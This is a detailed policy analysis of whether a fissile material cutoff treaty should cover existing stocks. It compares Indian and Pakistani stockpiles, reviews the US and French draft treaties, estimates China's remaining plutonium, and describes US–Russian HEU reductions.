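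| HEU for weapons (tonnes) | None | 3.1 | None | 5.5 ± 1.6 |
| HEU for naval fuel, about 30% enriched (tonnes) | 2.7 | None | 6.1 ± 2.4 | None |
| Unsafeguarded reactor-grade plutonium (tonnes) | 5 | None | 11 ± 6 | None |
| Warheads | 90–110 | 100–120 | 190 | 170 |

In 2014 India had more than three times as much weapon plutonium as Pakistan. By the start of 2025 India had about 1.2 times as much, and the gap had shrunk from 400 kg, enough for 100 warheads, to 110 kg, enough for fewer than 30. The margin of error on each country's 2025 figure is larger than the gap, so the estimates no longer show which has more.

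Pakistan caught up with India by building reactors. In early 2011 it had two plutonium-production reactors at Khushab, which together made an estimated 22 kg a year, and it now has four. Its stock grew by an average of about 43 kg a year between mid-2014 and the start of 2025, roughly what four reactors of that size would produce. India's weapon stock grew by about 15 kg a year. At these rates, Pakistan would overtake India around 2029, if it has not already.

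Including HEU changes the comparison much more. Pakistan's 5.5 tonnes would supply about 220 warheads at 25 kg each, and its plutonium another 155 at 4 kg each, for a total of about 375. India's weapon plutonium would supply about 180. Adding Pakistan's two figures assumes that each warhead uses only one of the materials, which seems roughly right given Crail's account of Pakistan moving from large HEU weapons to more compact plutonium ones. Even using the lowest estimates for Pakistan and the highest for India, Pakistan has enough material for about 260 warheads and India for about 225.

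The same calculation for 2014 gives about 165 for Pakistan and 140 for India. So India probably had no overall lead in material meant for weapons, even when Akram was warning that a treaty would freeze one. Pakistan could fairly reply that plutonium is more useful for the small warheads it wants. That was a serious point in 2014, when it had enough weapon plutonium for only about 40 of them, but it is much less serious now.

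India's naval HEU narrows the difference a little. It contains about 1.8 tonnes of uranium-235, enough for perhaps 80 warheads if India enriched it further. A cutoff would presumably ban that enrichment as production for weapons.

These comparisons over time are only rough. It helps that IPFM members produced both sets of material estimates, but the 2014 report gave no margins of error, and the current Pakistani figure assumes that Pakistan separates plutonium from all four reactors. The warhead counts are not an independent check, because Kristensen and Korda base them partly on estimates of how much fissile material each country has made. The counts moved in the opposite direction from the plutonium estimates, with India going from slightly fewer warheads than Pakistan to slightly more.

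Together, though, the figures suggest that India has put nearly all its weapon plutonium into warheads, while Pakistan has enough material for about 200 warheads beyond the 170 it has built. If both stopped producing fissile material tomorrow, Pakistan could keep expanding its arsenal, while India would have to use its reactor-grade plutonium to do the same.

### Should reactor-grade plutonium count?

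Pakistan's claim that India is ahead therefore depends almost entirely on the 11 tonnes of plutonium that India has separated from power-reactor fuel, which is fifteen times its stock of weapon plutonium. At the IAEA's cautious figure of 8 kg per weapon, the 11 tonnes would be enough for nearly 1,400 warheads, or between about 600 and 2,100 given the uncertainty. Diverting just a tenth of it would give India enough for around 140 more warheads.

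The estimate of India's separated plutonium was 5 tonnes in 2014 and has since risen by 6 tonnes. Some of the increase may come from revised estimates, since the current margin of error is just as large. But India could well have separated that much. Its three dual-use reprocessing plants can in principle handle 300 tonnes of spent fuel a year. At about 0.4% plutonium, that would yield 1.2 tonnes a year, about twice the rate needed for the increase.

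The case for counting this reactor-grade plutonium is that it works in a bomb, India has nuclear weapons, and nobody outside India inspects it. A cutoff-only treaty would also leave India free to use it, because India separated it before the treaty took effect. Pakistan's *Elements of a Fissile Material Treaty (FMT)* (2015), a working paper for the Conference, therefore asks for a definition of fissile material that includes anything usable in a weapon, with reactor-grade plutonium as an example.

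The case against counting this plutonium is that India made it as fuel for breeder reactors, which is why Kristensen and Korda do not list it as available for weapons. The United Kingdom's much larger stock of civilian plutonium is also outside international safeguards, so the same standard would count that stock too, though hardly anyone treats it as part of the British arsenal.

Much of this disagreement is about whether to judge India by what it could do or by what it plans to do, and no stock estimate will settle that. Putting the 11 tonnes of plutonium under safeguards could avoid that question, because Pakistan would not have to trust India's intentions and India would not have to concede that its reactor fuel was weapon material. India would lose the option of using the plutonium in weapons and would have to let inspectors into facilities it has deliberately kept closed, but this is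 a much smaller request than asking it to declare or reduce its weapon stock.

There is some evidence that safeguards of this kind might be enough for Pakistan. Kamran Akhtar, who ran the disarmament department at Pakistan's Foreign Office, said in 2017 that his government might consider a cutoff if members of the Nuclear Suppliers Group assured it that the treaty would put the eight reactors and the breeder programme under safeguards. Breeders make more plutonium than they consume, and much of it is weapon-grade. Akhtar did not say Pakistan would accept such a treaty, and he did not mention the plutonium India had already separated, but his condition did not involve cutting India's weapon stock.

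The complaint about uranium is weaker. Natural uranium is not fissile material under the treaty. To use it for weapons, India would have to enrich it, or irradiate it in a reactor and separate the plutonium, and a cutoff would ban both. If the waiver has left India with spare uranium, Pakistan has a reason to want a cutoff soon.

Pakistan can answer that a treaty would not reach whatever India makes in the meantime. That is true, but India's weapon plutonium has grown by only about four warheads' worth a year since 2014, which does not suggest that the extra uranium has made a large difference. (This is not conclusive, because outsiders might miss plutonium from one of the uninspected power reactors.)

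### Has delay helped Pakistan?

Critics suspect that Pakistan blocks the talks to gain time. Crail reported in early 2011 that Pakistan had hardened its opposition to a treaty just as it was preparing to strengthen its arsenal. Its later production fits that suspicion. Between 2014 and 2025 Pakistan added about 0.45 tonnes of weapon plutonium and 2.4 tonnes of HEU, enough for about 210 warheads. India added enough weapon plutonium for about 40. A cutoff in force from 2014 would have left Pakistan with less than half the weapon material it has today.

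Pakistan denies that it is pursuing an arms race. In February 2011 a Foreign Ministry spokesman said that Pakistan was mindful of the need to avoid one with India and wanted only a "credible minimum deterrent". Crail observed that nobody had explained what this minimum was. According to Dunya News' *Pakistan urges UN to halt arms race, calls for Kashmir talks* (2026), Pakistan's UN ambassador said in October 2026 that the country did not seek an arms race but would maintain the defence capabilities it needed.

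Mansoor Ahmed, a Pakistani researcher then at Harvard, gave a fuller defence at the same 2017 meeting as Akhtar. He said Pakistan was "striving for balance, not parity" and was responding to changes in India's forces. India was developing missile defences, which could stop some of Pakistan's missiles, and missiles with several warheads each, which could destroy more of Pakistan's weapons on the ground. If fewer of its weapons would survive and get through, Pakistan needs more of them to deter India as effectively as before.

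This concern is plausible. India tested its Agni-V missile with multiple warheads in March 2024, and during the conflict of May 2025 it used conventional weapons to strike Pakistani air and missile bases that analysts believe have nuclear missions.

Ahmed's argument explains why Pakistan would continue producing fissile material after it had caught up, but it also undermines Akram's. If Pakistan's needs depend on India's missiles and defences, equal stocks would not satisfy it. Nor would a treaty that covered stocks, because it would not limit missile defence. India could make a similar case about China, which its longer-range weapons increasingly seem meant to deter. It might therefore consider its stock inadequate even if Pakistan thought the two countries' stocks were balanced.

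The record does not show which came first, Pakistan's wish to build up its stocks or its fear of being locked into a smaller stock. Either would have led it to block talks in 2010, when it was well behind in plutonium. A government worried mainly about that gap would probably have softened as the gap narrowed. But Pakistan accepted the Shannon mandate in 1995, still supported it in a debate ten years later, and now rejects it. This counts somewhat against the gap in weapon plutonium as its real reason. It is consistent with a wish to produce more, and also with a genuine fear of the 11 tonnes, which have grown while the gap has narrowed.

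### The disarmament argument

States without nuclear weapons judge the treaty by the bargain in the NPT, in which they gave up nuclear weapons and the five nuclear-weapon states promised to pursue negotiations on disarmament. If the treaty covered only future production, the states without weapons would renounce production for weapons a second time, while the five would only promise not to restart it. Many states without weapons doubt that this amounts to disarmament.

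South Africa, which built six nuclear weapons and dismantled them before joining the NPT in 1991, is a prominent example of a state without nuclear weapons that wants stocks covered. Giuliano's *Japan assumes the CD presidency* reports that its ambassador told the Conference on Disarmament in March 2014 that South Africa supported starting negotiations but was sceptical of a simple cutoff on future production. He said the treaty would need to do much more to serve both disarmament and non-proliferation. Brazil has taken a similar position, and in 2010 it proposed dealing with existing material in a separate protocol.

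The joint statements of the Non-Aligned Movement, a group of about 120 mostly developing countries, also tend to ask for a treaty that serves both aims. But they are a poor guide to how many members want stocks covered, because India and Pakistan both belong to the movement and its statements have to be acceptable to both, though they disagree on the question.

British and French plans support the South African view. In 2021 Britain raised the ceiling on its stockpile from 225 warheads to 260. France has about 290 warheads and plans new bomber squadrons that will require more. Neither country needs new fissile material for these increases. At 4 kg per warhead, Britain's 3.2 tonnes of weapon plutonium would be enough for 800 warheads and France's 6 tonnes would be enough for 1,500. Both countries could therefore comply fully with a cutoff-only treaty and still enlarge their arsenals.

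In the February 2010 debate, Japan's ambassador answered this kind of objection by arguing that a cutoff would limit the total size of the world's arsenals and make further reductions possible, so it would serve disarmament as well as non-proliferation. Germany's ambassador agreed, and thought a cutoff was the logical next step after the NPT and the treaty banning nuclear tests.

They have a point that stopping production should come first, because eliminating old material achieves little while states are free to replace it. A cutoff would also limit China fairly soon, but it would probably not limit Russia or the United States for decades. It would make their reductions harder to reverse only after they had disposed of most of their reserves.

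Some states also fear that a cutoff-only treaty would legitimise existing arsenals. This is a weak legal argument, because a treaty that did not mention existing stocks would not give any state a new right to keep them. The NPT's disarmament obligation would still apply, and negotiators could say so in the preamble.

The political version of the argument is stronger. Once a cutoff was in force, the nuclear-weapon states could present it as their contribution to disarmament and resist demands for more. States without nuclear weapons have some reason to expect this, because they agreed in 1995 to extend the NPT indefinitely and are still waiting for the cutoff negotiations they were told would follow.

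Another objection is the burden of inspection. Most states without nuclear weapons would have little extra to do if the treaty relied on their current safeguards. But Pakistan's 2015 paper, for example, describes those safeguards as sufficient only with the Additional Protocol, an agreement that gives the IAEA wider access to information and sites. Brazil, which enriches uranium for power reactors at Resende, and Egypt have long declined to accept the Protocol. A cutoff could therefore bring them new inspection duties, while states with enough material for thousands of warheads would keep that material.

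Egypt and other Arab states also have a regional reason, similar to Pakistan's. Israel has around 90 warheads and enough weapon plutonium for about 215. If Israel joined a cutoff that excluded existing stocks, it would have to stop production at its Dimona reactor, but it would keep enough plutonium to more than double its arsenal and would not have to reveal that it had any. Unlike Pakistan, Egypt has no weapon programme to protect, so its security would not suffer if talks began and went badly.

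### Starting talks without a promise

That difference helps explain why most of these states have been willing to start negotiations first and argue about stocks later. In 2000 the parties to the NPT, including South Africa, Brazil and Egypt, called for negotiations to start immediately on the basis of Shannon's report, which did not guarantee that a treaty would cover stocks. In May 2009 they accepted the Conference's programme of work on the same terms. South Africa expressed doubts about a cutoff in the same speech in which it supported starting talks.

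In 2010, Fihn and Acheson, writing from the disarmament movement, agreed with Pakistan that the waiver for India had damaged the non-proliferation regime and disarmament. They wanted stocks included in the negotiations, but thought that governments could bring them in only after the Conference had adopted a programme of work. They did not think Pakistan's grievance justified another unproductive year.

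Akram said that many delegations considered Pakistan's position legitimate, and that his country was in any case ready to stand in "splendid isolation". He was probably right that many sympathised with his aim. Pakistan's 2015 paper says that the vast majority of the Conference's members want a treaty that genuinely advances disarmament, and that the Shannon mandate cannot achieve this. But states that wanted a more ambitious treaty did not necessarily support refusing to begin talks, and Pakistan was the only country blocking the start of negotiations when Crail wrote in 2011.

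Akram had a stronger argument when he asked why the Conference never pressed the states blocking its other business to be more flexible. He offered instead to begin negotiations on nuclear disarmament, which the nuclear-weapon states had long refused. Pakistan could therefore block a cutoff treaty and still present itself as the country asking for more disarmament.

Pakistan's own proposals only partly support that claim. The 2015 paper would leave material in deployed warheads and stored warhead components untouched until states negotiated a separate convention on nuclear weapons. Commenting on a similar 2014 version, IPFM suggested that Pakistan might intend to keep its entire stock in those forms. South Africa and Egypt want such material eliminated eventually, whoever owns it. If India put its civilian plutonium under safeguards, Pakistan might lose its best reason for refusing a cutoff,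 but most of the complaints from states without nuclear weapons would remain.

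## Why do most nuclear-armed states want to limit the treaty to future production?

The five nuclear-weapon states and India want existing stocks left out mainly because their arsenals, and any additions to them, depend on that material. They also want to keep the size and form of their stocks secret, and several of them argue that states would never agree to a wider treaty. These reasons are much stronger for excluding weapon material than for excluding civilian plutonium. Under a cutoff, Russia and the United States could go decades without producing more material, while China might run short of plutonium within a few years.

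### What the governments have said

The United States' *White Paper on a Fissile Material Cutoff Treaty* (2006) is the clearest American statement on the treaty's scope. It proposed a treaty that would not affect existing stocks or the production of naval fuel. The Obama administration accepted verification but kept the same scope. In a debate on 3 February 2011, its representative described a ban on production after the treaty entered into force (UN Geneva's *Conference on Disarmament Discusses Issues Related to Fissile Material*). The United States still belonged to a group called the Friends of FMCT, along with Britain and France, when the group's ministers met in September 2025 (United Nations' *The Friends of Fissile Material Cut-off Treaty (FMCT) Ministerial Meeting* (2025)). But two senior officials who set out American arms-control policy in February and May 2026 did not mention the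 treaty.

Britain told the Conference in 2011 that it wanted to ban "future production". In May 2025 it joined 22 other states and the European Union in a paper for the NPT Preparatory Committee, *Towards a treaty banning the production of fissile material for nuclear weapons* (2025), which called for talks based on the Shannon mandate. France set out its position in a full draft treaty in 2015. In 2005 Russia ruled out covering stocks. Its representative did not mention stocks in the 2011 debate, and said that Russia's main concern was how the treaty would define fissile material.

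In 2005, China also rejected including stocks. Its ambassador's *Remarks by H.E. Amb. SHEN Jian at the High-Level Segment* (Shen, 2026) supported a cutoff treaty under the Shannon mandate, provided that all the key states took part and the Conference agreed on a balanced programme of work. He did not mention stocks. India's ambassador said in 2011 that a ban on future production should be the treaty's defining feature. India's statement *High Level Segment on 24 Feb 2026* (2026) called the Shannon mandate "the most suitable basis for negotiations".

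Israel has made no comparable public case. According to *Fissile Material (Cutoff) Treaty* (2013), a review by the British-American research group BASIC, Israel has said it would not try to block negotiations but would probably not want to join the treaty. It has also demanded that Iran stop enriching uranium first.

These governments' most recent statements mostly endorse the Shannon mandate, which leaves open whether the treaty would cover existing stocks. Their explicit refusals to include stocks are older, but there is no sign that any of them has changed its mind. Supporting the mandate lets them avoid defending the exclusion of stocks in public.

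### The American and French drafts

Two nuclear-weapon states have written full treaty texts: the United States' *Draft Treaty on the Cessation of Production of Fissile Material* (2006, later withdrawn) and France's *Treaty Banning the Production of Fissile Material for Nuclear Weapons* (2015). Although they differ considerably on everything else, both would ban production for weapons only after entry into force, and neither would restrict existing weapon material.

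| | US draft, 2006 | French draft, 2015 |
|---|---|---|
| Existing weapon material | No duties | No duties |
| Material declared excess | No duties | Declaration is voluntary, but declared material may not return to weapons and is open to inspection |
| Existing civilian material | No duties | Compulsory declaration and inspection |
| New naval fuel | Permitted | Permitted, with inspection under a separate protocol |
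| Verification | No inspections | New organisation working with the IAEA, with inspections on demand |
| Entry into force | After all five nuclear-weapon states ratify | Same |
| Duration | 15 years, extendable by consensus | Unlimited |
| Notice of withdrawal | 3 months | 180 days |

The French government wrote that it added a clause on older civilian and excess material to its *French draft for a Treaty Banning the Production of Fissile Material* (2015) because the United Nations experts had paid attention to both. The clause makes the proposal slightly broader than a cutoff-only treaty. It would open about 190 tonnes of British, Russian and Indian civilian plutonium to inspection, more than all the plutonium in the world's weapon programmes.

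Those 190 tonnes include India's 11 tonnes of reactor-grade plutonium, which is Pakistan's best reason for refusing a cutoff. Since the treaty would also require inspection of any new plutonium, it would meet much of the condition that Pakistani officials described in 2017. But the draft does not define "civilian", so India could try to avoid inspection by describing some of the plutonium as non-civilian.

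The drafts also define "production" differently. The US draft excludes work on older fissile material that does not increase its total quantity of uranium-235 or plutonium. On a plain reading, India could therefore further enrich its existing naval uranium, now at about 30%, for roughly 80 warheads without breaking the treaty. The French definition covers any enrichment to 20% or above, so enriching the naval uranium for weapons would be a violation. Neither draft would stop a state from melting down an old warhead's plutonium and casting it into a new one.

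### Reserves for maintaining and replacing warheads

Nuclear-armed states want spare material so that they can repair warheads, replace old designs and build more warheads if a rival expands its arsenal. According to BASIC, the nuclear-weapon states see no need to produce more fissile material because they consider their stocks sufficient in present conditions. A treaty that reduced those stocks would remove the spare material.

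Repair and replacement do not require a very large reserve, because a new warhead can use the plutonium from an old one. SIPRI's figures imply a US military stockpile of about 3,700 warheads. At 4 kg of plutonium each, these contain about 15 tonnes. If the United States kept a further fifth as a reserve for repairs, it would need about 18 of the 38 tonnes it has.

The rest is useful mainly for expansion, and the US government has become fairly open about wanting that option. New START, the treaty that limited American and Russian deployed strategic warheads, expired on 5 February 2026. The next day Under Secretary of State DiNanno (2026), in *Note verbale dated 6 February 2026 from the United States Delegation*, told the Conference that his country "retains non-deployed nuclear capacity" which it could use to expand its forces. He probably meant mainly complete warheads in storage, but spare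 plutonium could also be used for expansion, though more slowly.

This is a coherent reason to refuse reductions, especially for a government that expects China's arsenal to keep growing. But a government that gives this reason largely concedes the point, made by South Africa and others, that a cutoff-only treaty would not cap the largest arsenals. The reason also doesn't justify keeping inspectors away from civilian plutonium that a government says it will never use in weapons.

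### Secrecy about designs and stock sizes

No government wants inspectors to learn how much material its warheads contain or how that material is shaped. The size of the total stock can also be sensitive, particularly for a state with a small arsenal, because it shows how many more warheads the state could make. In the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Statement by the Chinese Delegation at the Main Committee I* (2026), China accepted transparency measures only if they were voluntary and did not compromise national security. For Israel, any declaration of weapon material would end its official silence about its arsenal.

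Covering existing stocks would not have to expose warhead designs. The United States and Britain have published stock totals, which reveal little about any single warhead. Negotiators could exempt assembled warheads while covering everything else, and there are technical ways to check material without revealing its exact form. The French draft lets a state restrict inspectors' access to sensitive sites and make special arrangements for excess weapon material.

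Governments are becoming more secretive. Britain announced in 2021 that it would no longer publish how many warheads it has, and Kristensen and Korda regard this as part of a general trend. A declaration that seemed harmless to the British or American government in the 1990s might be harder to obtain now.

The secrecy argument can also be made against verifying a ban on future production. In 2006 the US government objected to such verification, partly because inspections might compromise core security interests. It added that inspections that only appeared effective could be worse than none, since governments might stop watching for violations themselves. If these objections are right, they count against any verified cutoff. A government that accepts inspectors at its enrichment and reprocessing plants, as France proposed, has accepted that it can protect secrets during inspections. It can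 still argue that secrets are harder to protect when inspections involve warheads, which is probably true.

### Fuel for naval reactors

The four states that run naval reactors on HEU do not want a treaty covering existing stocks to take this fuel away or expose details of the reactors.

A treaty could protect the supply of naval fuel without leaving the uranium available for weapons. IPFM's *Draft FM(C)T with article-by-article explanation* (2009) includes an option for states to promise not to use existing naval, civilian or excess material in weapons. Navies could still use their material as fuel. This promise would keep nearly 3,400 warheads' worth of HEU in the American naval reserve out of weapons. It would be hard to verify, because inspectors would have to track the uranium into a military reactor programme.

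New naval fuel raises the same problem under a cutoff-only treaty. du Preez called unsafeguarded naval HEU a dangerous loophole, since a state could produce it legally and then divert it to weapons. The French draft would require states to accept inspection of this production, but France admitted that negotiators might not finish the inspection protocol until after the treaty. States might therefore be able to make new weapon-usable uranium for their navies for some time before negotiators agreed how to inspect it.

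Naval fuel is a weak argument for limiting the treaty to future production. Negotiators would have to deal with it whether or not the treaty covered existing stocks, and leaving out the existing reserve would save them only part of the work.

### Would including stocks make agreement impossible?

Supporters of a cutoff often argue that a modest treaty is better than an ambitious one that is never concluded. When the United States presented its draft, its representative told the Conference that a cutoff treaty was the only item all members claimed to support, and therefore the only way out of the deadlock (UN Geneva's *United States Tables Draft Fissile Material Cut-Off Treaty* (2006)).

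The prediction that a treaty covering existing stocks would fail is at least half right. The states with almost all the weapon material oppose limits on it, each of them can block consensus, and a treaty on stocks would achieve little without them. But the prediction rests on these governments' own refusal, so they cannot fairly use it to justify that refusal to other states.

Leaving stocks out has not produced agreement either, because Pakistan can block consensus just as easily. If feasibility is the test, the best scope is the one the fewest necessary states would refuse. That could well be a compromise between the two positions, such as France's clause on civilian material.

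Several governments were already looking for such a compromise in 2011. Japan proposed distinguishing weapon stocks from material for other military uses and from declared excess material. Germany wanted a minimum of transparency, and Switzerland thought the treaty should cover stocks at least partially. New Zealand suggested putting stocks in separate protocols. The choice therefore includes options between a pure cutoff and a treaty that takes apart the world's arsenals.

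### Should separate reductions come afterwards?

France told the NPT review conference in 2015 that everyone could understand the need to turn off the tap before emptying the swimming pool. On this view, a cutoff stops production first, and the nuclear-armed states can then reduce their stocks through other agreements or on their own. The United States often points to its past reductions. Assistant Secretary of State Yeaw (2026), in *Statement by the United States to the NPT Review Conference*, said that the country had eliminated thousands of nuclear weapons since the 1990s.

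The tap analogy is a reason to include a production ban in a treaty on stocks, but not a reason to leave stocks out of a production ban, since one treaty could end production at once and set a later date for reductions.

A reasonable practical argument for separate agreements is that Russia and the United States, which have most of the material, could negotiate cuts with each other without waiting for 63 other governments. China agrees that they should go first. But no such negotiations are taking place. Nothing has replaced New START, and DiNanno described its expiry as the end of American "unilateral restraint". The United States wants China included in any new agreement, which Shen called neither fair nor realistic. Earlier reductions are also partly reversible. France, for example, plans to reuse material from its old warheads.

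In the 1990s, a government could plausibly tell other states to accept a cutoff and expect reductions to follow. Reductions have since largely stopped, so that argument is less plausible today.

### Does a cutoff cost the nuclear-weapon states nothing?

In the 2011 debate, Iran's ambassador argued that a treaty would add value only if it imposed a new commitment on the nuclear-weapon states, and that this would require covering all their stocks. He was close to the truth about material. The United States, Russia, Britain and France have all announced production moratoria, and none of them needs new material for the arsenals it is planning. (American officials date their own moratorium sometimes to 1988, when plutonium production for weapons ended, and sometimes to the 1990s.)

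The four would still give up the freedom to restart production, which any of them can now do without notice and without breaking a treaty. Under the French draft, a state would first have to withdraw from the treaty, explain its reasons to the UN Security Council and wait 180 days.

The French draft would also require each state to declare all its enrichment and reprocessing plants above an agreed size, including those already closed, and to shut down or convert the ones it had used for weapons. Each state would have to account for all new fissile material. If another party requested a challenge inspection, the head of the treaty's secretariat could refuse only by showing that the request was abusive or frivolous, though three-quarters of the executive council could still block it. According to France, states without nuclear weapons that already accept full IAEA inspection and the Additional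 Protocol should have no further duties.

The American draft would have placed almost no burden on the United States. It had no inspections, lasted 15 years and required only three months' notice of withdrawal. The charge is therefore fair against that draft but exaggerated against the French one. It is probably wrong about China under either draft.

### How far a cutoff would limit China

China has told others informally that it no longer produces material for weapons, and analysts believe it stopped making plutonium for them in 1991, but it has never made a formal pledge. BASIC reported that analysts attributed the lack of a pledge to American plans for missile defence and space weapons, and to China wanting to keep the option of producing more. Other governments are pressing it to make one. The EU has named China in its appeal for action before a treaty enters into force, and CISS (2026),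 a Pakistani research institute, reported that the United States had told the Conference that China was the only one of the five without a moratorium.

The calculation for China is simple. It has an estimated 2.9 tonnes of plutonium for weapons:

2,900 kg ÷ 4 kg per warhead = 725 warheads

China had about 620 warheads in January 2026 and enough plutonium left for 105 more. SIPRI's estimate of its arsenal grew by 20 warheads during 2025, and at that rate the plutonium would last about five years. DiNanno said that China was on track to have more than 1,000 warheads by 2030. That would mean adding about 95 a year, which would use up the plutonium early in 2027.

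A thousand warheads would need 4 tonnes, which is 1.1 tonnes more than China is thought to have. India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea together would take twenty years to produce that extra 1.1 tonnes for weapons at their recent rate. CISS also reported an American claim that China might reach parity with the United States in four or five years. If parity meant matching the whole US military stockpile, China would need roughly 12 more tonnes. A cutoff that took effect soon could therefore prevent a very large build-up, even though it would leave every existing Chinese warhead in place.

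Several things could change this result:

- **Plutonium per warhead.** At 3 kg each, China's stock would be enough for about 970 warheads. The average cannot be much above 4.7 kg, because the existing 620 would then need more plutonium than China has.
- **The size of the stock.** China publishes no figure. If the estimate is about 15% too high, the spare plutonium disappears entirely.
- **HEU.** China has about 14 tonnes, which could limit it even sooner. If each two-stage warhead used 20 kg, the HEU would run out at 700 warheads. If each used only 10 kg, China could make some warheads with HEU in place of plutonium and reach a total of about 1,000. These would probably be heavier, which matters for a missile that has to carry several.
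- **Civilian plutonium.** New reprocessing plants and breeder reactors could matter more than any of the above. Nearly all of China's power reactors are light-water reactors, which are cooled by ordinary water. Every 100 tonnes of their spent fuel contains about one tonne of plutonium, enough for 250 warheads at 4 kg or 125 at the IAEA's more cautious figure. Breeders can also produce weapon-grade plutonium. DiNanno accused Russia of helping China to obtain weapon-grade material, but did not explain how.

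The date a treaty took effect would therefore matter a great deal. China could not use plutonium it separated after that date in weapons, but anything it separated earlier would count as an existing stock. Under the American draft, China could put even its civilian stock into warheads, while under the French draft it would have to declare that stock and open it to inspection. If Washington mainly wants to limit China, it now has a good reason to prefer the French approach to its own old one.

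China's opposition to including stocks was odd, because a treaty that reduced them could force much larger cuts on Russia and the United States than on China, while a cutoff alone would leave their advantage in place. Perhaps China cared more about hiding the size of its own stock than about limiting theirs. It may also have seen little risk in supporting a treaty that Pakistan was likely to block. Both explanations are guesses, but China's build-up makes them more plausible than they were in 2005.

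### What a cutoff would do to the other four

Under a cutoff, India would soon have to stop expanding its arsenal or start making weapons from its reactor-grade plutonium. Its support for a cutoff makes more sense if it expects to keep the option of using that plutonium. The French draft would test this explanation, because inspection would make the plutonium much harder to use secretly.

A cutoff would end more production in Pakistan than in any other state, about twenty warheads' worth of fissile material a year, but Pakistan could still roughly double its arsenal using the material it has in reserve.

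Israel already has more plutonium than it needs, so ending production would do little to limit its number of warheads. It would mainly lose secrecy, because under a treaty like the French one it would have to declare any plant where it separates plutonium. North Korea's known plutonium stock is enough for only about ten warheads, so ending production there would make a large relative difference, though its HEU stock, whose size is uncertain, could supply more. North Korea is also among the states least likely to join. It told the Conference in 2012 that its nuclear deterrent preserved peace in the region.

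Both drafts define plutonium production as the separation of plutonium from irradiated fuel. A party could therefore keep running a military reactor and storing the spent fuel, then withdraw from the treaty and extract the plutonium. Doing so would take time and might be visible, but this option makes the notice period for withdrawal more important than it looks.

Neither the American nor the French draft would require any of these four states to ratify the treaty before it took effect. Pakistan wanted the treaty to wait until every state capable of producing fissile material had ratified it, which would let any one of them block it. The American and French rule also has a serious drawback, because the treaty could bind the five states that appear to have stopped producing material for weapons while the four still producing it stayed outside.

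## Have states reduced their stocks without a treaty?

Without a cutoff treaty, Russia and the United States have eliminated about 660 tonnes of highly enriched uranium (HEU) since the 1990s, but only about 5 tonnes of plutonium. The eliminated HEU equals 60% of the HEU that the world's weapon programmes still hold. The two countries completed most of these reductions by the end of 2013, and both have since backed away from commitments on the rest. Britain and France closed production plants, but this did not reduce their existing stocks.

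| Measure | Promised | Carried out | Could the state reverse it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Russian HEU sale, 1993 | 500 tonnes | 500 tonnes eliminated | No |
| US surplus HEU | 209 tonnes | About 145 tonnes diluted | Not for the diluted part |
| Plutonium from Russia's last production reactors, 1997 | About 15 tonnes kept out of weapons | None eliminated; US inspections have probably lapsed | Yes |
| Plutonium Management and Disposition Agreement, 2000 | 34 tonnes from each side | Almost none | Yes |
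| Trilateral Initiative, 1996–2002 | No fixed amount | None inspected | It never took effect |
| British and French plant closures | No cut in stocks | Plants shut | Yes, by building new plants |
| Annual plutonium reports | Reports only | 379 tonnes reported for 2024 | Yes, by not reporting |

### The uranium that Russia sold

In 1991 Thomas Neff, a researcher at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, proposed that Moscow dilute uranium from surplus warheads and sell it as fuel for power stations. In February 1993 Russia and the United States agreed to do this with 500 tonnes of the uranium over twenty years. *The U.S.-Russian Uranium Deal*, by Pavlov and Rybachenkov, is an insider's account. Both men had worked for the Russian government, and Rybachenkov had defended the deal before parliament, so they are not neutral about its success.

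Russian plants turned the weapon uranium into a gas and mixed it with a much larger quantity enriched to only 1.5%. If the weapon uranium was 90% enriched, the sum for the whole programme is:

(500 t × 90%) + (14,700 t × 1.5%) ≈ 670 t of uranium-235

Spread through 15,200 tonnes of fuel, that gives an enrichment of 4.4%, which is normal for a power reactor. Russia insisted on mixing the uranium in Russia because the exact isotopic composition of its weapon uranium was secret. American monitors measured the flow and enrichment in three pipes at each plant, two carrying the ingredients in and one carrying the product out. They had made 359 visits when the programme was nearly finished, according to Oak Ridge Today's *Deliveries are 95 percent complete*.

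The deal was profitable for Russia. Pavlov and Rybachenkov put its total revenue at up to $17 billion, or about $850,000 for each warhead's worth of uranium. In 1999, the year after Russia's financial crisis, the proceeds made up almost 3% of federal revenue. American nuclear power stations got about half their fuel from the programme.

Commercial terms also nearly ended the deal. The price had two parts, one for enrichment and one for the natural uranium that a plant would otherwise have needed to make the same fuel. In 1996 Congress privatised the American buyer and restricted sales of that natural uranium, so the company could no longer pay for it. Deliveries stopped for more than six months before the two governments agreed in March 1999 that Russia would take back an equivalent amount of natural uranium.

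That same year, nationalists in the Russian parliament called for withdrawal, complaining that the price was far too low and that the sale weakened the country's defences. Rybachenkov replied that Russia would still have about 700 tonnes of HEU, which is close to the current estimate of 680 tonnes. Russia gave up around two-fifths of its stock without having to lose any warhead it wanted to keep.

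The White House's *Statement by NSC Spokesperson Caitlin Hayden* (2013) marked the final delivery that December. Russia had refused to extend the deal, saying its nuclear energy industry would need the remaining surplus. A smaller joint project diluted another 16.8 tonnes before it ended in 2014, according to the Russian page of IPFM's *Countries*.

A state with enrichment plants could in principle enrich diluted uranium again. Russia can't do this with the uranium it sold, because it shipped the fuel to the United States for use in reactors. The sale is therefore the only large reduction that is irreversible in practice as well as formally.

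### America's own surplus uranium

The United States declared 209 tonnes of its own HEU to be surplus and, according to Pavlov and Rybachenkov, had diluted about 119 tonnes by 2013. No foreign government paid for this, though some of the diluted uranium had value as reactor fuel.

Progress has since been much slower. The American page of IPFM's *Countries* shows that the quantity waiting for dilution or disposal fell from 41.6 tonnes in September 2013 to 16.1 tonnes at the start of 2025, a little over 2 tonnes a year. At its peak, Russia diluted 30 tonnes a year. The Department of Energy plans to dilute only "hundreds of kg" in the coming budget year, according to its *Defense Nuclear Nonproliferation FY 2027 Congressional Justification*. At that pace, diluting the remaining 16 tonnes would take decades.

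The amount in or available for weapons was 361 tonnes at the start and end of those eleven years. The surplus that the government had already set aside shrank, as did the reserve for naval and research reactors. American officials can fairly cite the earlier dilution as disarmament, but it has not led to further cuts in the weapon reserve.

### Why plutonium was harder

Plants dilute HEU with uranium-238, which a weapon builder can remove only by enriching the uranium again. The American Nuclear Society notes that plutonium cannot be diluted this way, because there is no significant stock of non-fissile plutonium to mix in. A government can use plutonium as reactor fuel, which leaves what remains in intensely radioactive spent fuel. It can also mix the plutonium with other substances and bury it, but chemists could recover the plutonium from the mixture. Plutonium fuel costs more to make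 than ordinary uranium fuel, so disposal costs money rather than earning it.

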